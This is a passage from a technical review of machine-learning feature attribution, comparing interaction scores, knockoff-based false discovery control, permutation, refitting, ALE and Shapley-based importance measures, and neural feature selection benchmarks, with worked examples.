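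The score of input i is itself a function of all the inputs. Applying the method a second time therefore shows how much input j contributed to it. For two different inputs, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ f″ᵢⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ,

where f″ᵢⱼ is the second derivative of f with respect to xᵢ and xⱼ. This derivative measures how the effect of one input changes with the other, and it is zero everywhere if the two don't interact.

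For target A with a baseline of 0, the mixed second derivative with respect to x₁ and x₂ is 1, and the double integral of αβ is ¼, so Γ₁₂ is x₁x₂/4 and Γ₁₃ is 0. For target B, Γ₁₂ is 0 and Γ₁₃ is x₁x₃/4, so the scores identify the right pair for each target. To summarise a whole dataset, an analyst can average the absolute values, since the signed scores would cancel here because x₁x₂ is positive as often as negative.

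Each input also has a score Γᵢᵢ, which Janizek and colleagues call its main effect. The main effects and pair scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). For the product x₁x₂, Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ make up only half of this difference, and Γ₁₁ and Γ₂₂ make up the other half, although neither input has any effect while the other stays at 0. A non-zero Γ₁₁ is therefore not evidence that x₁ matters on its own.

The XOR of two bits can be written as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. With (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of 0 at (1, 1), the same as at (0, 0). Integrated Hessians gives ½ for each main effect and −½ for each of the pair scores, Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁, which shows that each bit raises the output and that the combination cancels the rise.

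Many networks are built from the function max(0, x), whose graph is two straight lines, so the networks' second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. After training, Janizek and colleagues replace this function with the smooth approximation log(1 + exp(βx))/β, which changes the predictions very little.

One test of Integrated Hessians used 10 independent normal inputs. The target was a weighted sum of 20 of the 45 possible pairwise interactions, which in one version took the form tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ). The interactions were removed in order of their scores, and the network was retrained to measure how quickly the error rose. In the tanh version, Integrated Hessians found the largest interactions faster than every other method tested except a sampled form of the Shapley interaction index. In data on how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, the scores showed a strong negative interaction between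 Venetoclax and Artemisinin, which separate data confirmed.

### Shapley interaction indices and pair gates

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens published in 1999, doesn't need derivatives. Let v(S) be the value of a set of inputs S, for instance the variance it explains. For two inputs i and j and any set S of the others, the index computes

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

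and takes a weighted average over all possible sets S. For target A it is 1 for x₁ and x₂ and 0 for x₁ and x₃. The number of sets doubles with each additional input, so large problems require sampling. In a timing test by Janizek and colleagues, even a version with 200 samples would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours for 500 inputs.

Gates can also select pairs during training. *NeurCAM* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2024) sorts examples into clusters with an additive model, a sum of functions that each take one or two inputs. Each two-input function has two selectors, and each selector settles on a single input as a temperature falls, like the nodes of the Concrete Autoencoder. The user sets the number of functions, so the result is a short list of pairs.

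Upadhya and Cohen found that the clusters were good until the temperature fell, which often made them much worse. They therefore penalise the model for departing from the earlier clusters. A selected pair doesn't necessarily interact, because a function of two inputs can also be a sum of separate effects, such as x₁² + x₂.

### Controlling false discoveries among pairs

With hundreds or thousands of pairs, some score high by chance, so the analyst needs a principled cutoff. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents Diamond, a method that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false pairs among those it reports. Diamond uses knockoffs, artificial inputs that depend on one another in the same way as the real ones but add no information about the target.

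1. Create a knockoff for every input and train a model on the real inputs and the knockoffs together.
2. Compute a pair score for every pair, except for an input and its own knockoff.
3. Predict each pair score from the individual importance of the two inputs, and keep only the remainder.
4. Report the real pairs whose remainder exceeds a threshold, and set the threshold so that the estimated share of false pairs stays below a chosen level.

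The estimate counts the pairs above the threshold:

(pairs with at least one knockoff − 2 × pairs of two knockoffs) / real pairs.

The factor of 2 corrects for the different numbers of each kind of pair. Thirty inputs form 435 real pairs, 870 mixed pairs and 435 pairs of two knockoffs. If nothing interacts and every pair is equally likely to pass, the numerator is proportional to (870 + 435) − 2 × 435 = 435, the number of real pairs.

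The third step is essential. Chen and colleagues found that raw pair scores tend to be high for any two inputs that are important individually, even if they don't interact. Without the correction, the method produced more false discoveries than its target allowed.

In tests on 10 artificial functions with 30 inputs, of which 10 mattered, Diamond met a target rate of 20% with every type of model, while three alternative procedures did not. On real data from 442 diabetes patients, it found an interaction between body mass index and blood triglycerides with three different models. Diamond can't distinguish direct interactions from indirect ones, so if x₁ interacts with x₂ and x₂ with x₃, it may also report an interaction between x₁ and x₃.

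The artificial inputs were independent, so these tests don't cover correlation. Their independence also weakens the evidence from a test in which Diamond still met its target with knockoffs meant to be invalid. Chen and colleagues made these knockoffs by shuffling each column separately, which destroys any dependence between columns. The inputs had no such dependence, so the shuffled columns were in effect valid knockoffs.

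Good knockoffs are harder to make when inputs depend on one another in complicated ways. *DiffKnock* (Ge and Lu, 2025) generates them with diffusion models, which are also used in many image generators. In simulations, this method found more of the relevant inputs than knockoffs from an older type of network did at the same target rate. It selects single inputs, but an analyst could use its knockoffs in Diamond, which accepts them from any generator.

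### Separating interaction from correlation

When v(S) is the variance that a set of inputs S explains, the Shapley interaction index for two inputs is v(both) − v(1) − v(2). Synergy and redundancy can cancel in this index, as they can in interaction information.

*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives an example with two normal inputs of variance 1. In the first case, the inputs are independent and the target is x₁ + x₂. In the second, they have a correlation of 0.5 and the target is x₁ + x₂ + √6·x₁x₂. In both cases, each input alone explains half of the target's variance and the two together explain all of it. Retraining a model on every subset would therefore give the same results for both, although only the second target contains an interaction.

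Their method, DIP, finds the difference by fitting an additional model. It looks for the best additive approximation g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) to the target. Whatever a full model can explain beyond this is the pure interaction, and

v(both) − v(1) − v(2) = variance of the pure interaction − dependence between g₁ and g₂.

In the second case, the interaction and the dependence each amount to 26% of the target's variance, so they cancel.

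The dependence term can also be negative. In the suppressor example, v(both) − v(1) − v(2) is half the target's variance, which looks like an interaction. Because the target x₁ − x₂ is additive, DIP attributes all of this surplus to dependence.

The method works for groups of inputs as well as pairs, so it can also break down the effect of removing an input and retraining the model. In Californian house-price data, removing longitude or latitude hurt predictions the most, mainly because they interact with the other inputs. Ocean proximity predicted prices well on its own, but removing it had little effect because the coordinates can replace it.

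### Curves that look like interactions

The pure interaction shrinks as the correlation rises, because an additive model can then imitate a product. This follows from the identity

x₁x₂ = ½x₁² + ½x₂² − ½(x₁ − x₂)².

The first two terms are separate curves, and the last is tiny when x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal. For normal inputs with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the formulas of König and colleagues give the pure interaction in x₁x₂ a variance of (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²), while the product itself has a variance of 1 + ρ². A single curve, x₁², also comes close to the product:

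| Correlation ρ | Share of the variance of x₁x₂ that is pure interaction | Mean squared difference between x₁² and x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 0.02 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the mean squared difference between x₁x₂ and x₁² is 0.02, while the variance of x₁² is 2. An interaction between two inputs is therefore barely distinguishable from a curve in one. Suppose the target is x₁x₂ plus noise with a variance of 0.2, a tenth of the product's variance. The pure interaction then has a variance of only 0.0002, and it takes about 9,000 examples for its estimate to be three standard errors from zero. If the inputs were uncorrelated, its variance would be 5,000 times as large.

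A network trained on such data may learn x₁², x₁x₂ or something in between, with nearly the same accuracy. Integrated Hessians would give the pair a score of 0 if the network learned x₁² and x₁x₂/4 if it learned x₁x₂. Each score is correct for its model, but neither shows which function produced the data.

The Shapley interaction index has the same problem when it is used to explain a single prediction, and its value also depends on how the method fills in missing inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are exact copies with mean 0 and variance 1, and both equal 2 in the example being explained. The models x₁x₂ and x₁² then make identical predictions on all the data.

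| How the method fills in a missing input | Index for x₁x₂ | Index for x₁² |
|---|---|---|
| With values from random examples | 5 | 0 |
| With values that fit the known input | −3 | −3 |

The first approach evaluates the models on combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 2 with x₂ = −1, where the two models differ. The second uses only realistic combinations and treats the models alike, but it gives x₁² a non-zero score even though that model contains no interaction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a similar conflict for the ordinary Shapley values of single inputs, where the two approaches can differ by an arbitrary factor if the inputs are perfectly correlated.

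Knockoffs can protect against a false claim of interaction, but they can't supply information missing from the data. Suppose the target is x₁² and x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.99. A valid knockoff of x₂ is just as correlated with x₁ as x₂ is, so a network is as likely to use x₁ with the knockoff as x₁ with x₂. This makes it harder for the false pair to stand out. But the knockoff must have a correlation of at least 0.96 with x₂. If the target is instead x₁x₂, the pair with the knockoff can score almost as high as the real pair, and the analyst will probably miss the interaction.

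## Measuring importance after training: permutation, refitting and Shapley values

An analyst can also ignore the gates and measure how a trained network's predictions depend on its inputs. This avoids at least one fault of gate scores, because shrinking a gate and enlarging its weights to compensate doesn't change the predictions. But when inputs are correlated, the common measures can still differ by a factor of ten on the same data.

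### Four measures on one example

In the formulas below, f is the trained model, xⱼ is the input of interest and x₋ⱼ stands for all the other inputs. Error means squared error.

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, is the rise in error after shuffling the values of xⱼ across examples. If x′ⱼ is the shuffled value, the score is

average of (y − f(x′ⱼ, x₋ⱼ))² − average of (y − f(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ))².

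Conditional permutation importance uses the same formula but draws x′ⱼ from the distribution of xⱼ given the example's other inputs, so the new value is always plausible in combination with them.

Refitting, also known as leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO, is retrain-based ablation measured in squared error. If f₋ⱼ is the model trained without the input, the score is

average of (y − f₋ⱼ(x₋ⱼ))² − average of (y − f(x))².

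Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Here the payout is explained variance. Let v(S) be the variance of the target that the best model can explain using only the inputs in S, and let D be the number of inputs. The score is

φⱼ = Σ |S|! (D − |S| − 1)! / D! × (v(S with j) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j. This is the average gain in explained variance from adding input j when the inputs arrive in random order. The scores of all the inputs add up to the total explained variance.

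Now suppose that y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, and the model has learned x₁ + x₂ exactly. The two inputs play identical roles, so each measure gives them equal scores.

| Measure | Score of each input | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2.00 | 1 + 1 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.38 | 2 × (1 − 0.9²) |
| Refitting | 0.19 | 1 − 0.9² |
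| Shapley value | 1.90 | (3.61 + 0.19) / 2 |

The permutation score measures how strongly this model responds to x₁ when x₁ varies independently of x₂. For a linear model with weight β on x₁, the score is 2β² regardless of the correlation between x₁ and x₂. The factor of 2 appears because shuffling replaces one random value with another, and the difference between two independent values has twice the variance of one.

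The conditional score measures how strongly the model responds to the part of x₁ that x₂ doesn't predict. Given x₂, x₁ has a variance of only 0.19, so its replacement value is close to the original.

Refitting measures the cost of doing without x₁. The new model gives x₂ a weight of 1.9 and loses only 0.19.

With two inputs, the Shapley value of x₁ is the average of the variance it explains alone and the variance it adds when x₂ is already in the model. Alone, x₁ explains 3.61 of the 3.80 units of variance, because it is correlated with x₂ and so also carries information about x₂. Added after x₂, it explains only 0.19 more.

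Removing both inputs raises the error by 3.80, ten times the sum of their two refitting scores. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) use the term "compensation effect" for the low scores that correlated inputs get from refitting and conditional permutation. The most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of inputs together and retrain the model.

All four measures detect inputs that matter only in combination, provided the models have learned the combination. If the target is the product of two independent ±1 inputs, each input scores 2 by permutation or conditional permutation, 1 by refitting and ½ by Shapley value.

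When two inputs are exact copies, permutation importance, like a gate score, depends on which solution training found. Suppose the target equals x₁, which has variance 1, and x₂ is a copy of x₁. A model that uses only x₁ gives permutation scores of 2 and 0, while one that averages the copies gives ½ and ½. Refitting gives 0 to both copies and the Shapley value gives ½ to both, whichever model the analyst started with.

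### Shuffling creates examples that never occur

Shuffling one input breaks its relationship with the others. If a dataset records both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men. In the example above, if the inputs are normally distributed, x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 1.34 (three standard deviations of their difference) in only 0.3% of real examples but in 34% of shuffled ones. The model has to extrapolate on these examples because its training data contained almost none like them.

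Suppose training had produced the model x₁ + x₂ + 0.3(x₁ − x₂)². On real examples, the last term adds only about 0.01 to the squared error, which would be hard to detect in a test on held-out data. On shuffled examples the term is large, and it raises the permutation score of x₁ from 2.00 to 3.07, while the conditional score stays at 0.38.

Hooker and Mentch tested the effect with ten inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a linear target. Inputs x₁ to x₅ had a weight of 1, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. Only x₁ and x₂ could be correlated. With 2,000 examples and no correlation, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked the inputs correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which had the same weight, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still ranked the inputs correctly,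 because a linear formula fitted to a linear target remains accurate outside the data.

A simpler experiment by Hooker and Mentch shows where the errors come from. They trained random forests on 200 examples in which the target was x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. A tree predicts the average target of the training examples in the same leaf. No examples had a large x₁ and a small x₂, so in that region some trees average examples where both are large and others average examples where both are small. The forest's prediction there therefore changes with x₂, which gives x₂ a positive permutation score. Predictions from neural networks trained on such data differed far more between networks outside the data than inside it.

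### TRIP, a test for extrapolation

Foote and Krizanc (2025) propose TRIP (Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation), which checks whether shuffling has made a random forest predict on inputs too far from its training data.

1. Add an artificial input of independent random numbers, then train the forest.
2. Shuffle one input. For each shuffled example, compute its average distance to the training examples that share a leaf with it.
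3. Do the same after shuffling the artificial input, which can't create unrealistic combinations.
4. Test whether the distances in step 2 differ from those in step 3 by more than chance would explain.

In simulations with eight inputs and 500 examples, two inputs with a correlation of 0.75 had p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-value for each independent input was well above 0.5. The test also flagged a pair made from the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which have zero correlation but determine each other almost completely. For a group of inputs with correlations of only 0.25, the middle half of the p-values ran from about 0.3 to 0.7, and ordinary permutation scores were only slightly higher than conditional ones.

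Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional score as the true importance and anything above it as inflation. But the two scores differ even for a perfect model, as 2.00 and 0.38 do above. A low p-value is good evidence that shuffling moved examples away from the training data, but it doesn't show how badly the forest predicted on those examples or which score suits the analyst's question.

The test also fails with many inputs, because distances in high dimensions become nearly equal. In simulations with 50 to 150 examples, p-values for dependent inputs rose steadily as the number of inputs grew from 10 to 250, with every distance formula tested. The proposed workaround is to combine the inputs into a few sparse components first, so the scores describe groups of inputs.

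### Restricted permutation

Conditional permutation avoids most extrapolation but needs a way to draw realistic values. A common method predicts xⱼ from the other inputs, shuffles the prediction errors and adds them back. This can still produce impossible values, such as a proportion above 1. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, change the scale before shuffling:

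1. Replace each value by its rank, and convert the ranks to a normal distribution.
2. Predict the converted xⱼ from the other converted inputs.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The last step can only return values within the observed range. The new examples provably have the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence among the inputs. A second version draws the new values as knockoffs on the normal scale.

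A repeat of Hooker and Mentch's ten-input test used 2,000 examples and 50 repetitions. For x₁ and x₂, the correct conditional score falls from 0.1667 without correlation to 0.0332 at a correlation of 0.9. With restricted permutation, linear models and neural networks gave scores close to the correct ones, while random forests varied more. The inputs in this test follow a Gaussian copula, so it is a favourable case for restricted permutation.

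Their example with Boston house prices is more realistic and shows a larger effect. A linear regression with pairwise interaction terms explained about 92% of the variance on test data. Ordinary permutation ranked the share of land zoned for large lots first, with a score of about 220. The variance of the prices is 84, so shuffling this input produced a much larger error than predicting the average price for every house. With restricted permutation, its score fell to 0.72, and access to highways and the property tax rate became the most important inputs.

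With knockoffs, however, the zoning score fell only to 54. In theory the two versions should agree, so at least one of them probably still created unrealistic examples. The Gaussian assumption may not hold for these data. The size of the problem also depended on the model. Restricting the permutations changed the scores much less for a random forest trained on the same data.

Shapley values can have the same problem if the method fills in missing inputs with values from random examples. For one house with a price of 8.8 and a predicted price of 6.0, the tax rate had a Shapley value of 448. One of the predictions used to calculate that value was about −1,000.

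### When conditional scores are too low

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object that conditional measures make a different and equally serious mistake. If we add an independent input x₃, also with variance 1, to the earlier example, so that y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃ + noise, then x₃ has a conditional score of 0.50 and a refitting score of 0.25. Both are higher than the scores for x₁, 0.38 and 0.19, even though a one-unit change in x₁ changes the prediction twice as much as the same change in x₃. The low scores for x₁ would be especially misleading if someone could later change x₁ without changing x₂.

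Their alternative uses accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley and Zhu had introduced in 2020 for drawing plots:

1. Divide the range of xⱼ into short intervals with about the same number of examples in each.
2. For each example, compute how much the prediction changes when xⱼ moves from the lower to the upper end of its interval and the other inputs stay the same.
3. Average these changes within each interval, and add up the averages from left to right to form a curve.
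4. Take the variance of the curve over the data as the main-effect score.

As a formula, the curve is

gⱼ(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ | xⱼ = z] dz,

with the integral running from the smallest value of xⱼ up to x. Each example's input moves only within its own interval, so the model hardly has to extrapolate. In the example, x₁ and x₂ score 1.00 and x₃ scores 0.25, whatever the correlation. Adding the troublesome 0.3(x₁ − x₂)² to the model leaves the main-effect score of x₁ at 1.00.

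Averaging in step 3 can hide interactions. If the prediction is the product of two independent inputs with mean 0, the changes cancel and each input's main-effect score is 0. Zhu and Apley therefore add a total-effect score, which joins the individual changes into many separate curves and takes the variance across them. In the product example, each input's total effect is 1 if both inputs have variance 1. In a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, the working-day input had a main effect of 0.09 but a total effect of 0.56 (both are square roots of the scores). The difference came mostly from its interaction with the hour, because the rush-hour peaks disappeared on days off.

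The comparison used artificial data with 10,000 examples. Inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ had equally strong separate effects, x₁ and x₂ also interacted, and x₂ and x₃ had a correlation of 0.9. The correct ranking therefore has x₁ and x₂ tied, ahead of x₃. All three models in the table explained about 97% of the target's variance. The scores are square roots.

| Model | ALE total effect of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Permutation importance of x₁, x₂, x₃ |
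|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.63, 1.63, 1.14 | 2.31, 2.32, 1.58 |
| Boosted trees | 1.65, 1.56, 1.17 | 2.29, 2.04, 1.77 |
| Random forest | 1.69, 1.65, 1.24 | 2.29, 1.87, 2.01 |

Permutation worked for the neural network but ranked x₃ above x₂ for the forest. ALE gave nearly the same results for all three models. It was also faster, taking at most about 3 seconds per input, compared with 10 seconds to a minute for permutation with 50 shuffles and 12 to 40 minutes for Shapley values.

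In a test with only 200 examples and two nearly identical inputs of similar importance, ALE scores varied much less across 100 neural networks than permutation or Shapley scores did. The largest gap between the two inputs' scores was 0.689 against 0.005 for the Shapley-based method and 0.202 against 0.379 for ALE.

The results depend on how a score uses the local changes. Borgonovo and colleagues built two indices of their own from the same kind of changes. In the ten-input test, one was far from the correct conditional scores, and the other scored x₁ and x₂ as if they were uncorrelated. The second result is an error if the aim is to measure unique information, but it is what Zhu and Apley want. An ALE score measures how the model responds to an input, so a high score doesn't mean the input is hard to replace.

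### MinShap

An input can have a high Shapley value even if it adds no information beyond the other inputs. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) illustrates this with a chain in which x₁ determines x₂, x₂ determines x₃ and x₃ determines the target, with independent noise of variance 1 at every step. Only x₃ is needed to predict the target, but the Shapley values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83.

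MinShap keeps the gains that a Shapley value averages and takes the smallest instead:

MinShapⱼ = min over S of (v(S with j) − v(S)).

For the chain, this gives scores of 0, 0 and 1. In the example with two correlated inputs, it gives each 0.19, the same as refitting. In practice, the method adds inputs in random orders, training models along the way, and selects an input if its smallest gain exceeds a threshold based on the noise in the estimate.

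MinShap assumes null monotonicity, which means that an input that adds nothing to some set of inputs also adds nothing to any larger set. XOR violates this assumption, so MinShap gives both bits a score of 0, although refitting correctly identifies both as necessary. Zheng and Raskutti prove that the assumption holds for data from a causal graph if there is no accidental independence of the kind found in XOR and the target doesn't influence any of the inputs. The second condition excludes the suppressor example, where x₁ contains the target plus noise.

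MinShap was tested with boosted trees and 50 random orders on four simulated problems with 20 inputs and 3,000 examples. It was more accurate overall than refitting, which tended to select irrelevant inputs. Stability was measured as the number of inputs selected by both runs in a pair, divided by the number selected by at least one of them, averaged over all pairs among 100 runs.

| Target | Stability of MinShap | Stability of refitting |
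|---|---|---|
| Mostly linear, with two products | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Non-linear, with products | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Products switched on and off by other inputs | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.67 |

Some of these targets contain inputs that act only through a product. In the first and third problems, such inputs have correlations of 0.5 to 0.9 with their partners, so each is informative alone, unlike an XOR bit. These two problems therefore don't contradict the weakness with XOR.

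Repeating the refitting test on many random halves of the data made it about as stable as MinShap, but took much longer. With small samples, MinShap did worse than refitting, and its accuracy fell as the number of relevant inputs grew. Sampling more input orders reduces false selections but makes it more likely that a useful input is rejected by chance.

More stable selection doesn't always give better predictions. On Californian house prices, MinShap with a random forest kept only latitude, longitude and income, with a stability of 1.00 and a squared error of 0.346. Refitting typically kept seven of the eight inputs, with a lower stability of 0.88 but also a lower squared error of 0.320, so some of the inputs that MinShap dropped were evidently useful.

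### When measures agree on zero

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proposes that any importance measure should, at minimum, give an input a score of zero exactly when it adds no information about the target beyond the other inputs, that is, when it isn't strongly relevant. The paper assumes that no input is a function of the others, which excludes exact copies.

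Refitting and conditional permutation provably meet the requirement under standard assumptions about the noise. Ordinary permutation does too, because the best possible model ignores an input that adds nothing, so shuffling that input can't affect its predictions. Shapley values in the form defined above fail the requirement. If the target equals x₁ and an irrelevant x₂ has a correlation of 0.6 with x₁, the Shapley values are 0.82 for x₁ and 0.18 for x₂.

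They also prove that for squared error and the best possible model, the refitting score is always half the conditional permutation score, as with 0.19 and 0.38. Refitting in effect replaces the prediction with its average given the other inputs, while conditional permutation replaces it with a second random draw. This doubles the score because the expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. The two methods therefore estimate the same quantity up to a factor of two, even though only refitting retrains the model.

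Their simulation used 5,000 examples with ten normal inputs and a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring inputs. The target was x₀ + 2x₁ − x₄² + x₇x₈. Measures that meet the requirement gave an irrelevant input a score of practically zero, while Shapley values and scores based on one input alone did not. The results were similar with boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and a fourth type of model. On bicycle rental data, different ways of estimating the refitting score gave similar rankings, but retraining gave the most variable results.

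The proof about permutation concerns the best possible model, so it doesn't contradict the experiment in which an irrelevant x₂ received a positive score. That experiment used forests trained on 200 examples with a correlation of 0.9. Even when permutation importance meets the requirement in theory, a particular trained model can still extrapolate. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also say they know of no fully valid significance test for permutation importance.

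### Choosing a benchmark for gate scores

Importance measures that agree on which inputs score zero can still rank the rest in opposite orders, so the choice of measure matters when an analyst uses one to judge gates. In the earlier example, y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃ + noise, and x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9. If the gates are trained with a penalty of λ = 0.2 for each open one, closing either gate 1 or gate 2 alone raises the error by 0.19, which is less than the penalty it saves. Closing gate 3 raises the error by 0.25, which is more. The best solution therefore has gates of 1, 0 and 1 (or 0, 1 and 1), and the remaining correlated input gets a weight of 1.9. The table compares gates of 1, 0 and 1 with six possible benchmarks.

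| Benchmark | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Rank correlation with the gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, gated network | 7.22 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Refitting | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Conditional permutation, full model | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Permutation, full model | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| ALE, full model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Shapley value | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

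The same gates look good or bad depending on the benchmark, even though every number in the table is correct. Reyero Lobo and colleagues recommend deciding which quantity to measure before deciding how to estimate it, and that order makes sense here too.

A test of whether a gate shows what its own network uses should compare the gate with permutation importance or accumulated local effects (ALE) in that network, because a separately trained model without gates may use the inputs differently. When inputs are strongly correlated, ALE is safer, or the analyst can check how far shuffling moves the examples from the data before using permutation importance.

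Refitting is the right benchmark for deciding whether future users can do without an input. It also suits gates trained with a penalty, but it is a harsher test of gates trained without one, because nothing in their training pushes them to close when an input has a substitute. The EEG study by Deshmukh and colleagues compared gates trained without a penalty only with retrain-based ablation, so it does not show whether these gates would agree better with permutation importance measured in their own networks.

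Shapley values are more suitable than refitting for judging whether an input carries any information about the target, since they assign importance to an input even when other inputs can substitute for it.

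## How neural selection methods perform in benchmarks

Most benchmarks of selection methods use the scores only to pick the top-ranked inputs, then judge that list by how many known relevant inputs it contains or by how well a newly trained model predicts from it. This tests whether a method puts the right inputs first. Because these benchmarks don't compare the scores with any of these importance measures, they don't test whether a gate of 0.9 indicates a more important input than a gate of 0.6.

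### Rings, XOR and a causal graph

*A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2024) compares twenty methods on artificial data with known relevant inputs. Each dataset has 1,000 examples. The relevant inputs stay the same while the number of pure noise columns grows, until there are 2,048 inputs in all. The methods include CancelOut with sigmoid and softmax gates, LassoNet, the Concrete Autoencoder and ten ways of explaining an ordinary trained network, but not stochastic gates.

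In four of the five problems the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so these problems test curved effects and interactions, not correlation:

- **Ring.** Two inputs are the coordinates of a point, and the target is 1 if the point lies in a ring around the centre.
- **XOR.** The target is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is above 0.5.
- **Ring and XOR.** The target is 1 if either rule holds, each with its own two inputs.
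- **Ring, XOR and sum.** The target is also 1 if the sum of two further inputs, plus noise, is high.

Unlike the XOR inputs, each ring input is informative by itself. The target is always 0 when the first coordinate is below 0.03, but it is 1 about 80% of the time when that coordinate is 0.26 and 46% of the time when it is 0.5.

A method's score is the percentage of a problem's p relevant inputs that it ranks in its top p. The table averages this score over all dataset sizes. The smallest datasets have no decoys, so every method scores 100% on them, and even a random ranking averages 18% to 25% across all sizes.

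| Method | Ring | XOR | Ring and XOR | Ring, XOR and sum | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 18.2 | 18.2 | 20.0 | 25.0 | – |
| Random forest | 100 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 | 21.4 |
| mRMR | 100 | 11.4 | 81.7 | 74.7 | 16.7 |
| Mutual information | 92.6 | 18.2 | 39.6 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 | 14.3 |
| Sigmoid gates | 34.1 | 60.6 | 37.5 | 55.8 | 16.7 |
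| Softmax gates | 26.5 | 31.8 | 24.6 | 40.3 | 9.5 |
| Gradients of a trained network | 31.8 | 57.6 | 34.6 | 53.9 | 14.3 |
| Concrete Autoencoder | 19.7 | 22.7 | 19.2 | 25.8 | 2.4 |
| FSNet | 20.5 | 18.2 | 21.2 | 25.3 | 0.0 |

Random forests and minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR) found both ring inputs at every size. mRMR is a filter that adds inputs one at a time, preferring those that are informative about the target and overlap little with the inputs already chosen. The neural methods failed because their networks never learned the ring. With more than 32 inputs, every model except the random forest predicted little better than chance. The ten methods for explaining the ordinary network therefore scored almost the same, between 29.5% and 34.1%.

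The order of the methods reversed on the XOR dataset. LassoNet ranked the two XOR inputs first at every size up to 512 inputs. Its average of 81.8% equals nine perfect results out of eleven, so it found neither input at 1,024 and 2,048. mRMR did no better than a random order, because neither XOR input is associated with the target on its own. Random forests have a milder form of the same problem. Splitting the data on one XOR input leaves both halves with the same mix of classes, so the tree's splitting criterion doesn't favor that split.

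As in the larger XOR problems described earlier, the data contain enough information to identify the right inputs, even among 2,048, but several of the networks memorised noise instead. Given 64 decoys and no relevant inputs, an ordinary network fitted all 1,000 labels perfectly. LassoNet didn't fit such data even with 2,048 decoys, which Passemiers and colleagues attribute to the cross-validation it uses to set its penalty. FSNet and the softmax gates didn't memorise noise either, but FSNet also failed to fit the XOR data with 32 or more inputs. After a 12-hour search for better settings, the ordinary network's AUC on XOR was still only 0.576.

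Sigmoid gates beat softmax gates on the largest combined problem, by 55.8% to 40.3%. With 2,048 inputs, the average softmax gate is about 0.0005, so the network receives very small numbers. Normalising the gated inputs improved training, but Passemiers and colleagues left this step out of the benchmark because it would have made the gates impossible to interpret. Only the sigmoid version had a penalty, so competition between the gates may not be the only reason for the difference.

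The Concrete Autoencoder and FSNet, which also uses a selector layer, performed about as well as ranking the features at random on all four problems. The Concrete Autoencoder trained for 30 passes through the data, which may have been too few, but FSNet trained for 2,000.

The fifth problem tests correlation with data generated from a causal graph. Seven inputs cause the target, directly or through other variables. Another 74 don't cause the target but are correlated with it because they share a cause with it. Most methods scored 14.3%, meaning their top seven inputs included one of the seven causes. TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for the random forest, did best but found only two. The Concrete Autoencoder found a single cause in six rounds of cross-validation, and FSNet found none.

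Methods that reward prediction have no basis for ranking a cause above a non-cause that predicts equally well. Yellow fingers, for example, predict lung disease because smoking causes both. But this explains only part of the result. When Passemiers and colleagues counted all 81 inputs connected with the target as relevant, TreeSHAP ranked only about 11 of them in its top 81. The other 70 or so inputs in that top 81 had no connection with the target.

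The scoring rule also penalizes methods that look for a small sufficient set of inputs. Such a method loses a point when it correctly drops a cause that acts only through another input.

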